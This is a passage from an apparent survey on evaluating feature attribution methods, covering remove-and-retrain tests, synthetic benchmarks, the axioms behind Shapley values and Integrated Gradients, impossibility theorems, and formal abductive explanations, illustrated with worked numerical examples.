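In a simpler task, the network counts white pixels on a black background, so black does represent absence. The tests agreed almost perfectly with the known truth, with correlations of 0.94 to 1.00. However, the researchers had adapted the tests to check whether removing each pixel individually changed the output. This identifies the white pixels directly, so close agreement was nearly guaranteed.

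### Removing features and retraining

One response to the out-of-distribution problem is to train a new network on the altered inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator computes attributions for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked fraction of pixels in each with an uninformative value. The evaluator then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. These steps are repeated for larger fractions, with five training runs for each setting. A steeper fall in accuracy means a better attribution method.

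The paper illustrates the benefit with simulated data in which four of 16 features are informative. An attribution method that ranks the 12 useless features first should score poorly. Under ROAR, accuracy does not fall until 75 percent of the features have been removed and the informative ones start to go. Without retraining, accuracy can fall sooner because the altered inputs differ from the training data, which makes the bad ranking look better than it is.

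A fall in accuracy after retraining is good evidence that the removed features were informative. If accuracy stays the same, the features may have been useless, or the remaining features may carry the same information. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) encountered this ambiguity with tabular data, where removing the features that KernelSHAP or Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy about as much as removing lower-ranked ones. The methods may have failed to find the important features, or most features may have carried information that other features also contained.

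Images are especially redundant because neighboring pixels are so similar. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy held steady until 70 percent of the pixels were removed. Smoother maps such as GradCAM's did much better, and when the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, it did about as well as GradCAM. A smooth map removes whole regions, whereas a scattered one probably leaves enough pixels for the new network to fill in the rest. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias toward blurry attributions in both ROAR and ROAD, a related test that avoids retraining.

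The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the class. In *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) altered 70 percent of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images in two ways. One version altered a central circle, which usually contains the object, and the other altered the center and a small area at the edge whose position depended on the class. The retrained networks had accuracies of 0.66 and 0.88, respectively. The second network had learned to use the altered edge area to predict the class, so an attribution method that produced such a pattern would score poorly even though it had removed the informative center.

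An even more basic limitation is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the evaluator wants to explain. Suppose the X-ray network relies entirely on the timestamp, and a saliency map correctly highlights it. Once the timestamp is removed, the new network can learn to recognize tumors and may be just as accurate, so ROAR would score the correct map poorly. ROAR measures how much information about the label is found only in the highlighted pixels, which is closer to the data ground truth than to the model ground truth.

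### Training the model on inputs with parts missing

Another solution is to include incomplete inputs in the original training data, so that inputs with features removed later resemble what the model was trained on. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does this with computer-generated birds. Each of 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a part, the software renders the scene again without it, revealing whatever was behind it.

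In half of the 50,000 training images, the bird is missing between zero and five randomly chosen parts. A bird with missing parts may fit several species, and training then treats every species that has all the remaining parts as equally correct. The network therefore learns to respond sensibly when parts such as the beak are missing.

Hesse and colleagues define a part's importance as the drop in the class's raw score when only that part is missing. They sum each attribution map's values within each part and compute the rank correlation between these totals and the five drops. In a separate test, they keep only the parts that a map marks as important and check whether the predicted species stays the same. For each method, they choose the cutoff for "important" that best balances missed parts against irrelevant ones. The table shows the average correlation, converted from their 0-to-1 scale,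 and the share of predictions that stayed the same. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT is a transformer for images.

| Method | VGG16: correlation | VGG16: same prediction | ResNet-50: correlation | ResNet-50: same prediction | ViT: correlation | ViT: same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 92% | 0.18 | 94% | 0.30 | 86% |
| GradCAM | 0.50 | 97% | 0.10 | 74% | 0.40 | 67% |
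| RISE | 0.46 | 73% | 0.12 | 75% | 0.58 | 71% |
| Input times gradient | 0.10 | 71% | 0.08 | 61% | 0.02 | 59% |

Most methods were better at finding a set of parts that preserved the prediction than at ranking the parts by importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that either the methods don't reliably measure relative importance, or one number per part is too simple to describe the network. The results also vary by network. GradCAM's correlation, for example, was 0.50 on VGG16 but 0.10 on ResNet-50.

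The two tests disagree even though the network's training included images of incomplete birds. On ViT, RISE had the highest correlation, but keeping the parts it selected preserved fewer predictions than keeping the parts selected by Integrated Gradients. Avoiding out-of-distribution inputs therefore removes one source of disagreement but leaves the one that Shanklin and colleagues describe.

### Silhouettes, time series and tables

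In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extend this approach to three other kinds of data. They turn the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which leaves 47 distinguishable species. To make a time series, they trace each silhouette's outline and record its distance from the center at up to 1,251 points. For both the silhouettes and the time series, the ground truth is the change in the model's output when one part of the bird is missing.

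The tabular data has three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

Here the ground truth for a feature is the change in the output when the feature's value falls by one step. This requires no baseline, and the altered input is always one that could occur in the training data.

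They tested nine methods, though not all on every kind of data. T-SHAP, which has two variants, computes Shapley values for segments of a time series. LORE derives its scores from simple rules that approximate the model near the input. Similarity measures the overlap between the attribution and the ground truth, treated as two distributions, with 1 for a perfect match. AUC measures how well a method ranks relevant positions above randomly drawn ones, with 0.5 for chance.

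| Method | Silhouettes: similarity | Silhouettes: AUC | Time series: similarity | Time series: AUC | Table: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
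| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 |

The gradient's near-perfect result on tabular data follows almost directly from the definition of the ground truth, which is the change in output after one small step in a feature. That change is approximately the gradient times the step size. Methods with a baseline of 0 measure a feature's effect relative to 0, which is not wrong about the model but can differ greatly from the effect of a small step. In the labeling rule, for example, lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.99 reduces the sum by only 0.00006, while lowering it to 0 reduces the sum by 0.5.

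KernelSHAP's result supports this reading. Three features allow only eight masks, and its 25 samples will usually include all of them, so its estimates should be close to the exact Shapley values. Its similarity of 0.601 is also close to those of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which used the same baseline. The low scores are therefore probably due more to the difference between a baseline of 0 and a single step than to estimation error.

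The time series result is harder to interpret. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues think KernelSHAP may have failed because it treated every time point as a separate feature and used a small set of reference series. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity but the highest AUC. LIME first divides the image into patches, which separates the bird from the background. This is enough for a high AUC, but LIME then distributed importance poorly among the bird's parts.

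The silhouettes may also bring back the out-of-distribution problem. The researchers remove a part by setting its pixels to the background value, so removing an eye or a wing in front of the body would leave a hole where a bird rendered without that part would show the body behind it.

The time series classifier was not very accurate, with an F1 of 0.63, but the ground truth is still valid because it comes from the model's own responses.

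### A ground truth that is itself an attribution

FunnyBirds and its extension define the importance of part j as s(x) − s(remove part j), which is the formula for occlusion. An occlusion method that removed the same parts in the same way would therefore get a perfect score. The benchmarks measure how closely other methods agree with part-level occlusion.

This matters whenever one part can substitute for another. If a network can recognize a species by either its beak or its wings, both parts have a true importance of zero, as with the earlier OR function, and the benchmark would count Shapley values that split the importance evenly between them as an error.

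FunnyBirds makes such redundancy likely. Its 50 species are a random sample of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts. In a sample of this size, about two thirds of the species differ from every other species in at least two parts, so they can be identified whichever single part is missing. For these species, a network that had learned the task perfectly would still give the correct species a probability of 1 after any one part was removed, and every part would get an importance of zero. The benchmark avoids this by using the class's raw score, which can fall without affecting the prediction if the scores of the other classes fall too. The ranking of parts may therefore reflect changes that make no difference to the prediction.

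Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the network processes each part separately, which may be false. They argue that attribution maps also give each feature its own score, so testing the maps on combinations of features makes little sense yet. However, Shapley values divide joint effects into individual scores, and one can test whether a method has divided them as intended.

The benchmark could support such tests because its five parts have only 32 combinations and its training data includes birds with any number of parts missing. An evaluator could record the network's score for all 32 combinations and compute exact Shapley values, every minimal sufficient set and the effect of removing each part alone. The evaluator could then compare each method with the ground truth that matches its definition, without giving the network unfamiliar inputs. The drops in score from removing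 single parts would still be the right standard for a user who wants to know what the network would predict if the bird had no beak.

### Reasons for denying credit

In some settings, rules and purposes narrow the choice of measure. In the United States, a creditor that refuses a loan must usually tell the applicant the principal reasons. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that this duty applies fully when creditors use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty and the official interpretation remain in force.

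Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to show how a setting can justify some choices without settling others. The rule requires a ground truth about the model, so a notice that listed a factor the model ignored as a reason for denial would conflict with the rule, even if that factor were a good predictor of default. Creditors don't have to explain how a factor affected the decision, so the notice is a rationale rather than a set of scores, and measures of exact numerical agreement are less relevant.

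The setting also helps determine the baseline. A notice explains why the creditor denied the application instead of approving it, so the baseline should be an approved applicant. One method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The notice is also supposed to help applicants see where they fell short. Both considerations favor a baseline close to the passing score over an applicant with an excellent record.

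Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It groups related features into factors, uses Shapley values to divide among these factors the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference, and selects the factors with the largest shares. The reference can be near the threshold, but the researchers' example uses a profile at the favorable 75th percentile of every feature.

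Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure always selects the notice that maximizes a version of faithfulness correlation with Shapley weights. An auditor who used that measure would approve every notice the procedure produced, so the audit would be uninformative unless the auditor could justify the measure separately.

They test the choice on an applicant with four unfavorable factors. A short credit history and high use of available credit raise the model's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley values are 2 for each of the first two factors, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for inquiries. The table compares three possible notices with two reasons each.

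| Reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of drops when each is corrected alone | Drop when both are corrected | Log-odds added by these two alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 | **5.5** |
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | **8** | 4 | 4 |
| High credit use, missed payments | 5 | 7 | **7** | 3 |

The Wells Fargo procedure would produce the first notice, as would sufficiency (the last column). Ranking factors by their separate effects would produce the second, although correcting both of its factors would help no more than correcting one. Comprehensiveness, the drop when both factors are corrected, is highest for the third notice, tied with the one that names short history instead of high credit use.

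All three notices name factors that the model scored, so we can't choose between them on the accuracy requirement alone. If the recorded credit use were a mistake, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting any factor in the first notice. But the first notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record. This is a good argument against using Shapley values when the purpose is to help people find errors.

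It does not always justify ranking factors by their separate effects. If a model adds a single penalty when at least one of two factors is unfavorable, and both are, changing either factor alone does not remove the penalty. The ranking therefore gives both factors zero, and the notice could omit them.

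## Axioms for attribution scores and what they fail to guarantee

When an attribution does badly on a test that alters the inputs, the fault may lie with the attribution method, the model or the unnatural inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, could not think of an empirical test that separated these causes, so they designed Integrated Gradients from axioms, which are conditions that any attribution should meet. A proof that a method meets an axiom applies to every model and data set it covers. But it guarantees only what the axiom states, which is often not what users want to know.

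### Five common axioms

Let φᵢ(s) be the score that a method gives feature i when it explains model s at input x with baseline b.

| Axiom | Formal condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Σ φᵢ(s) = s(x) − s(b) | The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input |
| Linearity | φᵢ(αs + βt) = αφᵢ(s) + βφᵢ(t) | Mixing two models mixes their attributions in the same proportions |
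| Symmetry | If swapping features i and j never changes s, and xᵢ = xⱼ and bᵢ = bⱼ, then φᵢ(s) = φⱼ(s) | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores |
| Dummy | If s never varies with feature i, then φᵢ(s) = 0 | Features that the model ignores get no credit |
| Implementation invariance | If s(z) = t(z) for every input z, then φᵢ(s) = φᵢ(t) | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores |

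Completeness makes the size of a score meaningful by requiring the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline. The gradient doesn't satisfy this. For 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 2) with a baseline of 0, the output rises by 7, but the gradient's components add up to 5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness most valuable when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not only to pick the top class.

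If a method satisfies the dummy axiom, a nonzero score proves that the model depends on the feature for at least some inputs. But a score of zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature, because the feature's effects may cancel out.

LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. In the earlier example from Rao and colleagues, adding and then subtracting the same unit left a network's output unchanged but altered its LRP scores. Sundararajan and colleagues object that training could produce either of two such networks by chance, so the difference between them is unimportant. A user who wants to know how a network computes its output might disagree. The axiom also applies only to networks that agree on every input they could receive. Hao's two text classifiers agree on every real string but not on every possible input vector, so the axiom allows them to have different attributions.

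### Which axioms single out Shapley values

Once the value function is fixed, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy completeness, linearity, symmetry and dummy. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a short proof. It starts with functions that equal 1 if every feature in some set T is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives 0 to each feature outside T, and symmetry and completeness give 1/|T| to each feature in T. Every value function that is 0 when no feature is present is a weighted sum of such functions, so linearity determines its scores.

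For x₁ OR x₂, the weighted sum is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. x₁ gets a credit of 1 from the first term, 0 from the second and −1/2 from the third, for a total of 1/2, as before. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness from a different set of axioms, in which a consistency condition replaces linearity.

These proofs take v as given, so the axioms hold for v, which may behave differently from the model. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) illustrates this with a model that has two features, x and y, and returns y². Nearly all the data are split evenly between the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the average output is about 2.5. The input to explain is a very rare point, (5, 5), with an output of 25. Under the conditional value function, either feature alone identifies the rare point, so each receives 11.25, half of the 22.5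 difference, even though the model never uses x.

They also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, yet conditional Shapley values gave nonzero scores to the other seven. In the extreme case, measurements are so precise that no other patient shares any of a patient's values. Each feature alone then identifies the patient, and all ten get the same score whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would produce this result. Treating similar values as equal reduces the problem, but the user then has to decide how similar they must be.

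When the value function uses a single baseline, the dummy axiom holds for the model itself. The user still has to choose the baseline, and none of the five axioms helps with that choice.

### Which axioms single out Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a single baseline both satisfy all five axioms, but they can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where x₁ is the smaller number at every point after the baseline, so it attributes the whole output to x₁. Shapley values are computed by changing one feature at a time from its baseline value to its input value and averaging over both orders. The output stays at 0 until both features have changed, so each gets 1/2. Sundararajan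 and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

Both methods belong to the family of path methods, which add up the gradient's contributions along a route from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients takes the straight route, while Shapley values average over all routes that change one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that Integrated Gradients is the only symmetric path method.

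Both uniqueness claims were too strong. The first relied on a cost-sharing theorem from economics, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) showed that the theorem does not apply directly to neural networks. Lerma and Lucas found counterexamples to the second. Symmetry restricts a path only when two features have the same value and the same baseline, so a path can be straight in those cases and curve in all others.

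*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repairs the argument with additional axioms. Non-decreasing positivity requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baselines towards their input values. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are averages of path methods whose paths never turn back. Affine scale invariance requires a feature's score to stay the same when its units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Under this axiom, the path must keep the same shape for every input and baseline. Among methods that use a single path that never turns back, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both affine scale invariance and symmetry.

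Another characterization of Integrated Gradients uses proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is 0. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), the output is 64. Integrated Gradients splits it into 16 and 48, while the Shapley values are 19 and 45. Only Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality together with linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality makes more sense for dividing profits among investors than for explaining models.

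Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer Integrated Gradients in another case, where the output is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ and both features equal 2. Shapley values divide the credit equally, while Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101 because x₁ makes up 100 of the 101 factors in the product. Which split is fairer depends on the use. If either feature were 0, the output would be 0, so someone who wants to know which feature is indispensable has no reason to favor x₁. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method.

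### Equal attributions, opposite behavior

Suppose a model predicts how much a patient will improve on a given dose of a drug. The patient takes a dose of 2, and the baseline is 0. Consider two possible models:

A(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and B(x) = 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

| Dose | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The dose is the only feature, so completeness alone determines its score, which is 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and every other complete method must return this number. A doctor cannot tell from the score whether a higher dose would help, because a higher dose raises model A's prediction and lowers model B's.

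*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem is general. It treats the user's question as a hypothesis test. For example, the null hypothesis might be that raising a feature slightly does not increase the output, and the alternative that it does. The user sees the attribution and chooses between the two with some rule, possibly a random one. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right across models for which the null hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right across models for which the alternative is true.

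A user who ignores the attribution and answers "increase" with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can achieve a higher sum. In the example, the rule's input is 1 for both models, so it answers "increase" with the same probability q for both. It is right with probability q for model A and 1 − q for model B, the same as a guess.

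The proof extends this to several features by considering models that are sums of one-feature functions, s(x) = s₁(x₁) + … + s_d(x_d). For these models, Bilodeau and colleagues call an attribution method "linear" if feature i's score depends only on sᵢ. The linearity and dummy axioms together imply this property, and completeness then fixes the score at sᵢ(xᵢ) − sᵢ(bᵢ). The attribution vector therefore stays the same if one replaces sᵢ with a function that has the same values at the baseline and the input but has the opposite slope near the input.

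The theorem needs two conditions. First, the class of possible models must contain both versions. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces are enough, and ReLU networks can represent them. Second, the baseline must lie outside the neighborhood in question, so that the function can bend between the two. If the baseline is a distribution, some of it must lie outside.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three uses of attributions: describing a model's local behavior, finding spurious features, and advising people how to change a decision. In their experiments on trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often little better than guessing, which suggests that the problem extends beyond artificial functions.

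Their remedy is to define the question and then answer it by evaluating the model repeatedly, which can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. In the dose example, one evaluation at 2.5 distinguishes the models. To check a whole neighborhood, a user can evaluate the model at random points within it. If the model behaves unexpectedly on 5 percent of the neighborhood, the probability that 60 random points all miss this behavior is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. Rarer behavior requires more evaluations, and the model must still respond sensibly to the altered inputs.

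### What the theorem does not rule out

Complete scores are still exact for the quantity they define. In the dose example, the patient's dose raised the prediction by 1 in both models compared with no dose. The theorem also concerns the worst case over a class of models, so knowing more about the model can make the scores informative. If a user knows the model is linear, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the slope. For 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 2), x₂ has a score of 4 and a distance of 2, so its slope is 2.

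The theorem does not cover methods that violate either condition, but those methods are not necessarily reliable. The gradient does not satisfy completeness, and it correctly returns 1 for model A and −1 for model B. It would fail if the user asked about a larger change and the function bent again just above 2. Conditional Shapley values for correlated features do not satisfy Bilodeau and colleagues' version of linearity, because one feature's score can depend on another feature's function. The theorem therefore does not cover them, but they can give credit to features that the model ignores.

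Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem shows how little they guarantee. Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. These axioms also do not guarantee that a feature with a high score is statistically associated with the target, since Haufe and colleagues list both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients among the methods that assign importance to suppressor variables.

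*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a feature ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated and equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change when the model changes, so it is not stable. A stable ranking that orders every pair of features must be wrong about one of the models. Leaving the correlated features tied avoids this error but makes the ranking incomplete. The paper's method uses an ensemble of models, and the resulting ranking is not guaranteed to be right for any single member.

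### Local approximation and recourse

Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem applies whenever the simple model used as the explanation cannot match the network everywhere, whether or not the attributions satisfy completeness. It therefore applies to straight-line explanations of model B for doses from 0 to 2, because model B's output rises to 2 at a dose of 1 and then falls. The straight line with the smallest maximum error is 0.75 + 0.5x, which is off by 0.75 at doses of 0, 1 and 2. It slopes upwards at the patient's dose, where model B slopes downwards. The line 3 − x is exact near the patient's dose but off by 3 at a dose of 0.

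Attribution scores are also limited as a source of recourse, meaning advice on how to change an unfavorable decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove that no method that returns one attribution per input can be both recourse sensitive and robust for every model. An attribution is recourse sensitive if its signs point towards a change that would achieve the user's goal whenever such a change is within reach. It is robust if a small change in the input never causes a large jump in the scores.

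A model with one feature and a score of |x| shows why. Suppose it accepts people with a score of at least 1, and each person can change x by at most 1. Someone at x = 0.1 can succeed only by increasing x, so the attribution must be positive, while someone at x = −0.1 can succeed only by decreasing x, so it must be negative. The same holds however close the two people are to 0. At 0, both directions work, so the attribution may have either sign but cannot be zero, which means it must jump from negative to positive there.

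The jump is correct here because the two people need opposite advice, so an abrupt change in an attribution is not always an error. For many other models, the best direction never reverses and the two requirements are compatible. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and suggest returning several attributions for one input, which at x = 0 could include both directions.

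### Networks that add up separate contributions

The limits so far concern explanations of existing models. A developer can instead design a model whose output is a sum of known contributions. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, call such models self-attributing neural networks and write them as

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) · h(x_Gᵢ)

where Gᵢ is a group of features, h makes a prediction from that group alone and θᵢ is the group's weight. Group i's contribution is αᵢ = θᵢ(x) · h(x_Gᵢ). The contributions add up to the output by construction, but they may not predict what happens when only some features are present. You and colleagues measure this with the insertion error. For a target function g and a set S of present features, with all others at 0, it is

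|g(x_S) − g(0) − Σ αᵢ|

where the sum covers the groups that lie entirely within S.

The study room shows why single features are not enough. Its score is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. If the book contributes 3 and the other objects 0, the insertion error is zero for every subset except the full room, where it is 2. No other contributions give a smaller total error over all subsets. The total score of subsets with an odd number of objects minus the total for those with an even number is 8 − 6 = 2 for the study room, but always 0 for a sum of separate contributions, so the errors must total at least 2. Completeness requires the contributions to add up to 5, which raises the minimum total error to 6. The Shapley values attain this minimum.

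Two groups eliminate the error. The book alone contributes 3, and the group of all three objects contributes 2. You et al. prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups.

They also prove a lower bound on the total error for single features when the target is the sum of two products that share a third of all features, and calculate that this bound grows exponentially with the number of features. The average error can still be small, because the number of subsets also grows exponentially. With 30 features, assigning every feature a contribution of 0 gives a total error of 2,048 over about a billion subsets, so the average error is tiny, although the error on the complete input is still 2.

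You et al. conclude that models with one feature per group cannot predict well on such data. This is true if each contribution depends only on its own feature, as in some earlier designs. But their formula lets the weights θᵢ(x) depend on the whole input, so a flexible enough model could still predict every output correctly. For such a model, the bound limits what the contributions reveal about subsets, not its predictive accuracy. The products describe interactions between features. You et al. call these correlations, but features can interact without being correlated.

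Sum-of-Parts turns an existing network into a grouped model. For each input, an attention module selects up to 20 groups of features. Each group contains the 20 percent of features with the highest attention for that group. The original network, with its weights unchanged, makes a prediction from each group. A second attention module gives each group a weight, often zero, and the output is the weighted sum of the predictions. Without the limit on group size, a single group containing every feature could reproduce the original network's output without explaining it.

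You et al. report the best performance among self-attributing networks on their image and text tasks. A single group of features is a poor substitute for the whole image. On a set of ImageNet photographs, the original network's error rate rose from 9.7 percent to 32.7 percent when it saw only the top 20 percent of features selected by LIME.

The design guarantees how much each group adds to the output, but it doesn't make the network's computation within a group any easier to understand. The module that selects the groups also sees the whole input, so its selection may convey information about the answer.

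### Faithfulness as a condition on training

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build faithfulness into the training of a language model. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a model, a stated family of changes and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the change in output that the scores predict differs from the actual change by at most ξ.
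- Validity: the model's training included such changes or explicitly prepared the model for them.

The family of changes should be named because scores that predict one kind of change may fail on another. The minimum total error of 2 also applies to removing objects from the study room, so if ξ were below 2/7, at least one of the seven possible removals would violate agreement under any three scores. Validity concerns out-of-distribution inputs, which the FunnyBirds benchmark addressed by training classifiers on birds with missing parts.

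Steerling-8B is a model with 8 billion parameters. During training, a mask token replaces a random share of the text, from none to all of it, and the model learns to restore the missing words. The mask token is therefore a baseline for missing text that the model was trained on. Before producing an output, the model splits its internal state into known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. The raw score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions of these three parts, so the concept scores meet the agreement condition with ξ = 0 for changes made at this split.

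Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models, the concept module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow as computing power increased a thousandfold. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. These results are good evidence that the design sacrifices little performance, but they concern concepts, not the attribution of outputs to input words.

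To score input words, Madsen and colleagues use Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the baseline, and they describe the path as running through states on which they trained the model. But in training, each word is either visible or masked, while the path also contains blends of a word's vector and the mask's vector. If all the words move along the path together, as in standard Integrated Gradients, the scores can depend on how the model responds to these blends. Completeness then ensures only that the scores add up to the effect of masking the whole text, so a word's score can differ from the effect of masking that word alone.

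Masking one word at a time and recording the drop avoids both problems, and Madsen and colleagues formally define input attribution this way. These scores are by definition exact for removing any single word, but they can still be wrong for removing several words together, as occlusion was for the study room.

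## Proofs that a selected set of features is sufficient or stable

Axioms constrain attribution scores, but many users see only a rationale and want to know whether its features are enough to produce the prediction. Empirical sufficiency tests check this by replacing all other features with a single baseline, such as black pixels. A proof can instead cover every value those features could take, so it needs no baseline.

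### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. Suppose a model predicts class c for the input x, and let Ω be the set of inputs that the proof covers. A set of features R is sufficient if the model predicts c for every input in Ω that agrees with x on R. R is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and removing any one of its features would make it insufficient.

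Abductive explanations are stricter than the earlier minimal sufficient sets, which only had to preserve the prediction with the other features at a baseline. In Camburu's beer review, the appearance keeps the rating at 1 when the words about smell and taste are absent. But a different taste would change the rating, so an abductive explanation of that exact rating must contain all three aspects.

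The deletion algorithm finds an abductive explanation by starting with every feature fixed at its value in x and freeing one feature at a time. After each step, it runs a verifier to check whether the prediction can now change. A verifier is a program that either proves a property for all inputs in Ω or returns an input that violates it. The algorithm fixes the feature again if the prediction can change and leaves it free otherwise.

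Take a function of three inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. At (1, 1, 1), the algorithm runs as follows:

| Step | Features still fixed | Can the output change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free x₁ | x₂, x₃ | No, because two inputs are still 1 | x₁ stays free |
| Free x₂ | x₃ | Yes, (0, 0, 1) gives 0 | Restore x₂ |
| Free x₃ | x₂ | Yes, (0, 1, 0) gives 0 | Restore x₃ |

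The explanation is {x₂, x₃}. One pass is enough because freeing more features only adds inputs that the verifier must check, so a feature that the algorithm had to restore can't become free later.

Starting with x₂ gives {x₁, x₃}, and starting with x₃ gives {x₁, x₂}. All three sets are correct, and only the order determines which one the user sees. A user who sees {x₂, x₃} would be wrong to conclude that the function ignores x₁.

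The order can also affect the size of the set. For x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1, 1, 1), freeing x₁ first gives {x₂, x₃}, while freeing x₂ first gives {x₁}. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls both sets minimal, because neither can lose a feature and remain sufficient, but only {x₁} is a minimum explanation, meaning one of the smallest possible size. The deletion algorithm guarantees only minimality. A good order would free the least important features first, but the user is still trying to find out which features are important.

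### The cost of a proof for a neural network

A verifier can check all eight combinations of three binary inputs, but thirty binary inputs have more than a billion combinations, and pixels can take far more than two values. Exact verifiers for neural networks solve a logical or optimization problem instead of listing every input. Solving that problem becomes intractable for realistic networks, and the deletion algorithm has to solve one such problem per feature. Researchers therefore usually limit Ω to inputs in which each pixel differs from its value in x by at most a small amount ε.

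Freeing many pixels at once would save time, but it is unsafe to test each pixel separately and then free all those that pass. In the two-out-of-three function, for example, any one input can be freed, but no two can be freed together.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, solves this problem with linear bounds. For each wrong class, it computes an upper bound on how far that class's score could exceed the predicted class's score anywhere in Ω. Because the bound is linear, each pixel adds its own worst-case amount, and the amounts for several pixels can be summed. FAME can free a batch of pixels together if, for every wrong class, their total stays within the predicted class's lead, as given by the bound when no pixel changes.

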